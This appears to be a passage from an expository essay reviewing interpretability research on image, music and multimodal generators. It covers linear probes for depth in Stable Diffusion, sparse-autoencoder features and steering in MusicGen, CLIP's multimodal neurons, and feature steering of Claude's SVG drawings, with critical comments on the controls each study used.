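Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used both methods on the first version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images without depth information. They tested whether its denoising network represents which pixels belong to the main object in a scene and how far away each part of the scene is.

"Beyond Surface Statistics" started with 1,000 pictures, each generated in 15 denoising steps. Nobody can measure distances in an invented scene, so other models labeled the finished pictures. TRACER outlined the main object and MiDaS estimated relative depth. Removing unsuitable pictures, such as distorted ones and flat comic art, left 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing.

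The probes were linear, which means that they could only multiply the activations at each location by fixed weights and add up the results. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for every step and for each of the network's 16 self-attention layers, where different parts of the picture exchange information. They scored the predicted outlines with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

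A is the area that the probe predicts and B is the area that TRACER outlined. Two areas of equal size that overlap by half score 0.5, and a perfect match scores 1. For depth, the score is an average error, so lower is better.

| Where the probe looked | Outline, step 5 | Outline, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
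| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights (best result) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

Probes did far worse on the random network, so their accuracy on the trained network came mostly from what that network represented. By the last step, a probe could find the object's outline fairly well in the autoencoder, which turns the latent into pixels, but it could recover little about depth. The denoising network had much more depth information than the probe found in the autoencoder.

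The information also appeared early. A probe could outline the main object by the second step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise to a person and TRACER detected nothing in it. By step 5, another probe could recover the layout of a hotel room, while MiDaS couldn't estimate depth from the decoded pictures until step 11.

Chen and colleagues found this surprising, but the network's task makes it less so. Predicting the noise in a latent amounts to predicting the finished picture. If ε̂ is the predicted noise, rearranging the formula for adding noise gives an estimate of the clean latent:

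ẑ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

Early in the process, this estimate is usually blurry, but it may already show roughly where things are. A fairer comparison would decode it instead of the noisy latent and give the result to TRACER and MiDaS.

### Moving an object from the inside

In their interventions, Chen and colleagues shifted the main object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They then adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction matched the shifted outline, and let the network finish the picture from the same prompt and starting noise. They changed activations only in the first five steps, because later changes couldn't move the object effectively. In a similar experiment, they shifted the whole depth map and changed activations in the first three steps.

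Five shifts for each test picture gave 1,855 interventions of each kind. The median overlap between the requested outline and the object's new outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. The original pictures scored that high because a large object still covers much of its old area after a shift. A perfect match scores 1, so the typical result got a little less than halfway from no change to complete success. The median depth error fell from 1.02 to 0.63. In one series, repeated interventions moved a motorbike across a picture.

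The experiment used the original picture as its baseline and did not test a random change of the same size to the activations. The missing control matters less than usual because a random change is unlikely to move an object to a chosen place. The result is therefore good evidence that the network uses these activations to position objects.

It is harder to say how three-dimensional the representation is. In a smaller experiment, the researchers added a second object to the depth map and moved it farther away. The generator drew the new object in the right place and, in some pictures, made it blurrier or smaller as its distance grew. The researchers had already shrunk the object in the depth map to match its distance, so the smaller size isn't evidence that the network understands perspective. The blur is better evidence because the depth map didn't specify it.

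In a separate study from the same period, Gyeongnyeon Kim and colleagues also found depth information early in the denoising of another diffusion model, although they used a more complex, nonlinear probe. Later work on Vision Banana fits these findings, since Google's image generator learned to make accurate distance maps, but its extra training may have taught it part of that skill. Other results limit what we can conclude from a good internal layout. Qwen-Image often put objects in the wrong relative positions, and Kang's video models generated convincing motion without learning the law behind it.

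Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the internal layout follows the prompt. Researchers could test this by starting from the same noise with the prompts "a dog in front of a car" and "a dog behind a car", and checking whether the probe's depth map changes in the right direction. If it didn't, the network would have a usable representation of depth that the prompt didn't control.

### Notes, chords and tempo

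*Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynTheory, a collection of artificial clips for testing whether models represent musical concepts. Each set of clips varies one concept and keeps distractions to a minimum. With real recordings, a probe could guess a fast tempo from the sound of electronic dance music, but SynTheory's tempo clips contain only clicks.

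The collection has seven sets: notes, intervals, scales, chords, chord progressions, tempos and time signatures. Twelve notes in nine octaves on 92 instruments give 9,936 combinations, 88 of which are silent because the sound library couldn't produce them. The chord set has 13,248 clips, with four kinds of chord on each of 12 starting notes.

The researchers fed four-second clips into MusicGen and an older generator, Jukebox, without any text. They averaged the activations over time, trained a small two-layer probe on each of the generator's layers, and reported the result from the best one. The tempo test was stricter than the others because they trained the probe on the middle 70% of tempos and tested it on slower and faster ones.

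The table also includes *chroma*, a standard calculation that adds up a sound's energy for each of the 12 notes across all octaves. The combined features are chroma and two other standard summaries of a sound. The tempo column gives R², where 1 means perfect prediction.

| | Notes | Scales | Chords | Chord progressions | Tempo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jukebox | 95.1% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 97.1% | 0.993 |
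| MusicGen, small | 89.7% | 94.9% | 99.0% | 94.2% | 0.969 |
| MusicGen, large | 86.6% | 90.5% | 98.9% | 90.1% | 0.965 |
| Chroma | 95.4% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 86.9% | 0.847 |
| Combined features | 94.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 86.8% | 0.947 |
| Guessing | 8.3% | 14.3% | 25.0% | 5.3% | – |

MusicGen's scores alone don't show that it has learned music theory, because chroma, which involves no learning, did better than every size of MusicGen on notes, scales and chords. A probe can apparently identify a chord from almost anything that preserves the sound, so 99% on chords doesn't show that MusicGen treats chords as a concept. Wei and colleagues accept that the simple features did about as well as MusicGen overall, and call for harder tests. A comparison with an untrained MusicGen would also help by showing how much of the score came from learning.

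Chord progressions are more informative. Six of the ten major-key progressions use the same four chords in different orders, so knowing which notes occurred isn't enough to distinguish them. The small MusicGen scored 94.2%, and the best of the simple features scored 87.2%. Part of this advantage may come from memory, because MusicGen's activations at each moment depend on what came before, while the simple features were averages over the clip, which lose most of the order.

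The small MusicGen also beat the large one on all of these tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model may encode music theory more efficiently. The large model's lower scores could instead come from the probes, which used the same settings for both models even though the large model's activations have 2,048 numbers and the small model's have 1,024.

### Features that nobody asked for

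Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to test. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once, and researchers then try to work out what each one responds to. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, applied this to MusicGen. If x is a vector of activations, the sparse autoencoder calculates:

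h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = V · (the k largest entries of h, with the rest set to 0) + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and the autoencoder learns the numbers in W, V, b and c. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. The largest version turned 2,048 activations into 65,536 features, with at most 100 active at a time.

Singh and colleagues collected activations by playing MusicGen about 160,000 clips, mostly ten seconds long. Each MusicGen token lasts only about 20 milliseconds, too short for anyone to interpret, so they averaged each feature's activation over a whole clip. They kept the features that were active in 1% to 25% of the clips they used for checking. This left 4,697 features across all layers, model sizes and settings, half of them from a single autoencoder on an early layer.

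Some of these features match familiar categories. One responds to taiko drums and similar low drums, another to Baroque harpsichord, and another to rock guitar solos. Others respond to clips that clearly share a quality with no standard name, such as electronic beeps and glitches, a single sustained note on any instrument, or sentimental pop piano with a mechanical, computer-made rhythm. Different autoencoders sometimes learned nearly the same feature. Three of them learned one for distorted rock at the same layer, which makes it less likely that the feature is an accident of one training run.

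The researchers labelled those examples by hand. For the thousands of others, they used a Gemini model to describe what the ten most strongly activating clips had in common, and collected tags from standard audio classifiers. They scored the labels with CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP. CLAP gave the highest scores to labels from the oldest of four Gemini models, which is a reason to be wary of its scores. Eighty people also chose the best label for sets of clips and rated their confidence, which averaged 3.96 out of 5 for the classifier tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. But people can be confident about a vague label, so a stricter test would count how often they could pick out a feature's own label from labels made for other features.

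### Steering the music

To see whether the features affect the output, Singh and colleagues added them to MusicGen's activations while it generated music from the neutral prompt "Simple melody":

x′ = x + α · β · d

Here d is the feature's direction, β is its highest activation in its example clips, and α is the strength, which they set to 1. They then used CLAP to measure whether the music had become more similar to the clips that normally activate the feature.

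Steering increased similarity for 15% to 35% of the features, depending on the layer and settings, and for 268 of 1,071 (25%) overall. Singh and colleagues call this a non-trivial fraction, but a change with no particular effect should increase similarity about half the time. A rate of 25% suggests that steering at full strength often damaged the music or changed it in the wrong direction, unless it left many pieces unchanged.

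The listening test is better evidence. Ten people each heard ten sets of three versions and, for each set, chose the version that matched a clip representing the target feature. One version was unsteered, one was steered with the feature, and one was steered by the same amount in a random direction. The listeners chose the feature-steered version 66 times out of 100 and each of the others 17 times.

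The random direction is the right kind of control, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The sets came from the 50 features that steered best according to CLAP, about 5% of those tested, while the random versions were not selected this way. Choosing the best of many attempts can make a weak effect look strong, as it could with the avocado armchairs. Generating new music for the same 50 features and repeating the test would remove this advantage. The 66% is probably too high for selection alone to explain, so at least some features seem to control what MusicGen produces.

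### Chords as a family

A musician who knows what a major chord is can play one starting on any note. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, looked for this kind of knowledge by searching for groups of related features. Moving every note of a C major chord up by one semitone gives a C♯ major chord, and after 12 such steps the chord is C major again. If the notes have numbers from 0 to 11, moving note p up by k semitones gives:

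T(p) = (p + k) mod 12

The C major chord consists of notes 0, 4 and 7, so moving it up one semitone gives 1, 5 and 8. Lin and Xia call the full cycle an *orbit*.

Researchers trained three sparse autoencoders together on copies of the same music at neighbouring pitches. All three had to activate features with the same numbers at the same moment. This encouraged feature 50 in one autoencoder to represent the same thing as feature 50 in the next, but a semitone higher. By matching features between the autoencoders, the researchers could find which feature in a single autoencoder represents the next semitone after another. Following these links from feature to feature sometimes led back to the starting feature after 12 steps.

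The method found a ring of 12 features for major chords and another for minor chords. Once someone has identified the C major feature from a few examples, they can name the other 11 from the ring. Given the correct times of chord changes, the rings in one model correctly identified the chord, including whether it was major or minor, for 79.0% of the playing time in a collection of Chinese pop songs. A linear probe trained with chord labels scored 81.5%.

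The models in this study, MuQ and MusicFM, represent music for analysis but don't generate it. The researchers acknowledge that their method also favours rings of 12, because they shifted the music by twelfths of an octave. They didn't intervene on the features. Researchers could do that in a generator, MusicGen, by finding the major-chord ring, replacing the C major feature with the next one in the ring when a C major chord is due, and listening for C♯ major.

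Lin and Xia found that a linear probe could detect the home note of a musical key, but the sparse autoencoders found no feature for it. They then estimated the key by adding up the chord features according to a few rules from music theory. In one collection, this gave the exact key of 64.1% of the songs, compared with 64.9% for a program built to detect keys. So a probe might succeed by combining information about chords, even if nothing in the network stands for the key itself. Lin and Xia conclude that a concept isn't necessarily explicit in a network just because a linear probe can recover it. However, a sparse autoencoder may also miss a concept that the network contains.

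The same doubt applies to the depth probes, which may estimate distance from an object's blur, size and height in the picture. The intervention doesn't fully rule this out, because changing those features would also make an object look farther away.

### From the word to the sound

None of this research shows that the generators link words to music. Wei and colleagues gave the generators only audio, and Singh and colleagues also found their features using only audio. A feature that responds to harpsichord recordings might have no connection to the word "harpsichord", just as a listener can recognise the instrument's sound without knowing its name. The steering experiment didn't use the word either, because the prompt was always "Simple melody".

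Singh and colleagues say they left text out because the available captions are too sparse and noisy, and because no reliable tools exist for isolating the text's effect. But a limited test seems possible with features they have already found. Researchers could prompt MusicGen with "Baroque harpsichord" and check whether the matching feature becomes active. They could then suppress that feature and see whether the harpsichord disappears while the tempo and melody stay roughly the same. Another prompt could describe the instrument without naming it, for example "a keyboard instrument that plucks its strings". If this also activated the feature, the result would be closer to cross-modal recognition, although the text encoder might already have linked the description to the name.

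The same method could check whether the prompt "grief" activates anything beyond the features for slow tempos and minor keys.

### Neurons for both pictures and words

The best-known evidence of a concept shared between pictures and words comes from CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to the same subject in very different forms. One "Spider-Man" neuron responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider", and the comic-book character. The researchers compared these neurons with ones in the human brain, including one that responded to the actress Halle Berry.

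The words reached CLIP's image encoder as pictures of writing, so the neuron is evidence that CLIP had learned to read some words, not that its two encoders share a neuron. This ability also causes errors. Goh and colleagues confirmed that attaching a written label to an object can make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label names. A person who sees a carnation labelled "peony" recognises the flower and notices that the label is wrong.

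These neurons help CLIP recognize images, but CLIP can't generate them. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) extended this work to a language model that had been trained only on text before it was connected to images. It found neurons that respond to particular things in images, and changing their activity could remove those things from the model's captions. This is causal evidence that the neurons help the model describe images, but it isn't evidence about how models generate images from words.

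### Separate features with bridges between them

Later work suggests that sharing may be less direct than a single neuron for both forms. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on the final vectors of CLIP and three similar models, using 600,000 vectors from the pictures and captions in COCO. They gave each feature a modality score:

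m = (average activation for pictures) / (average activation for pictures + average activation for text)

A feature scores 1 if it is active only for pictures, 0 if it is active only for text, and 0.5 if it is fully shared. Almost all features in the four models scored close to 0 or 1. So even in a space built to bring pictures and captions together, pictures of carnations and the word "carnation" would typically have separate features.

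Such features can still work together. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this with a *bridge score* for each pair of features i and j:

B(i, j) = average of (zᵢ for a picture · zⱼ for its caption) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here z is a feature's activation and d is its direction in the shared space. The score is high if the two features are often active for matching pictures and captions and point in similar directions. Many features were nearly perpendicular to the directions that separate pictures from text, which suggests that they mostly encode content.

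Bridges of some kind must exist, however, because CLIP's training directly increases the similarity between pictures and their captions. If the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors well, adding up B for all pairs of features gives roughly the average of this similarity. The score is useful because it identifies which features are responsible for the similarity, but it doesn't show what removing one would do.

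The split between picture and text features may also come partly from the method used to find them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard sparse autoencoders tend to separate the two even when the vectors are aligned. Its own method picks features one after another, accounting for the differences between pictures and text in the early steps and finding shared concepts in the later ones. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's training instead of adding an autoencoder afterwards, and reports that the features stayed multimodal. It is therefore premature to conclude that CLIP has no shared concepts.

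Rare features call for extra caution. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points, the average similarity between their full sets of 4,096 features was 0.16. For the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation, it was 0.92. A common feature, such as one for dogs, would therefore probably appear every time, while a rarer one, such as one for carnations, might not.

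### Recognising and drawing a smile

The work closest to finding a single feature for both recognising and drawing uses pictures made of text. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude models with faces drawn in keyboard characters and in SVG, a code that describes pictures with shapes and coordinates. They removed any comments that might name the parts. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature was active for the eyes in both kinds of drawing and for descriptions of eyes in several languages.

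The feature depended on context. An @ sign didn't activate it alone, but did after a few characters that outlined a head. In SVG, a small circle activated it only if the code for the face came first. When the researchers moved the eyes to the top of the code, the feature no longer activated, although the finished picture would still have shown a face. So the model was reading the drawing in order, rather than seeing it all at once as a person would. In a drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths activated on a red collar after the researchers moved the mouth elsewhere in the code.

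Researchers asked a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write code that draws a simple smiley-style face, and changed the model's internal features as it wrote. They had found these features using ordinary sentences about smiles, cats and other subjects. Suppressing a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and suppressing it less strongly produced a straight mouth. Increasing a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers.

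The smile is a good test because the model writes it as numbers. In the example face, the mouth is a curve with both ends at y = 60 and a third point at y = 80, which pulls the middle down because SVG measures y from the top. Changing the 80 to 60 makes the mouth a straight line, and lowering the number further makes it a frown. There is no obvious reason why a feature that only made the word "smile" more likely would also change this number in the right direction.

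These results call for caution because Tarng and colleagues describe them as preliminary and give examples instead of success rates. Both the prose and the drawings were text, so the work doesn't cross modalities in the usual sense. Tarng and colleagues also distinguish "perceptual" features, which respond to a smile that is already there, from "motor" features, which make the model more likely to produce one. The motor features worked better for steering. The "say smile" feature was also active just before the mouth of an existing face, so it was involved in reading as well as drawing. Perception and production may still rely on partly different features.

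### What one shared representation would have to do

A fuller test would need a unified multimodal model, such as BAGEL, that can both read and make real pictures. Researchers could look for a carnation feature using only photographs and questions about them, so that the model's own drawings didn't affect the choice. They would then suppress the feature and test how well the model names and draws flowers. If the model uses the same representation for both tasks, it should have trouble naming carnations in new photographs and drawing them when asked for "a flower commonly gifted on Mother's Day", but should still name and draw peonies as well as before. Increasing the feature should make it call a peony a carnation, and draw a carnation when asked for a peony.

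Random changes of the same size should affect both tasks much less. If suppressing the feature affected only naming, the model would probably be using something else to draw, as we would expect from the work on modal aphasia.

Even if the model fails both tasks, the feature might represent only the word "carnation", which the model needs for its answer and perhaps also to turn the description into a drawing. Researchers could check this with tasks that don't require the name, such as finding the two photographs in a set that show the same kind of flower, or redrawing a photographed flower from another angle. If the model failed at these too, that would show that the feature represents more than the word.

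If a model has two separate but connected features, cutting the connection should stop it from drawing a carnation from a description, but it should still be able to redraw one from a photograph.
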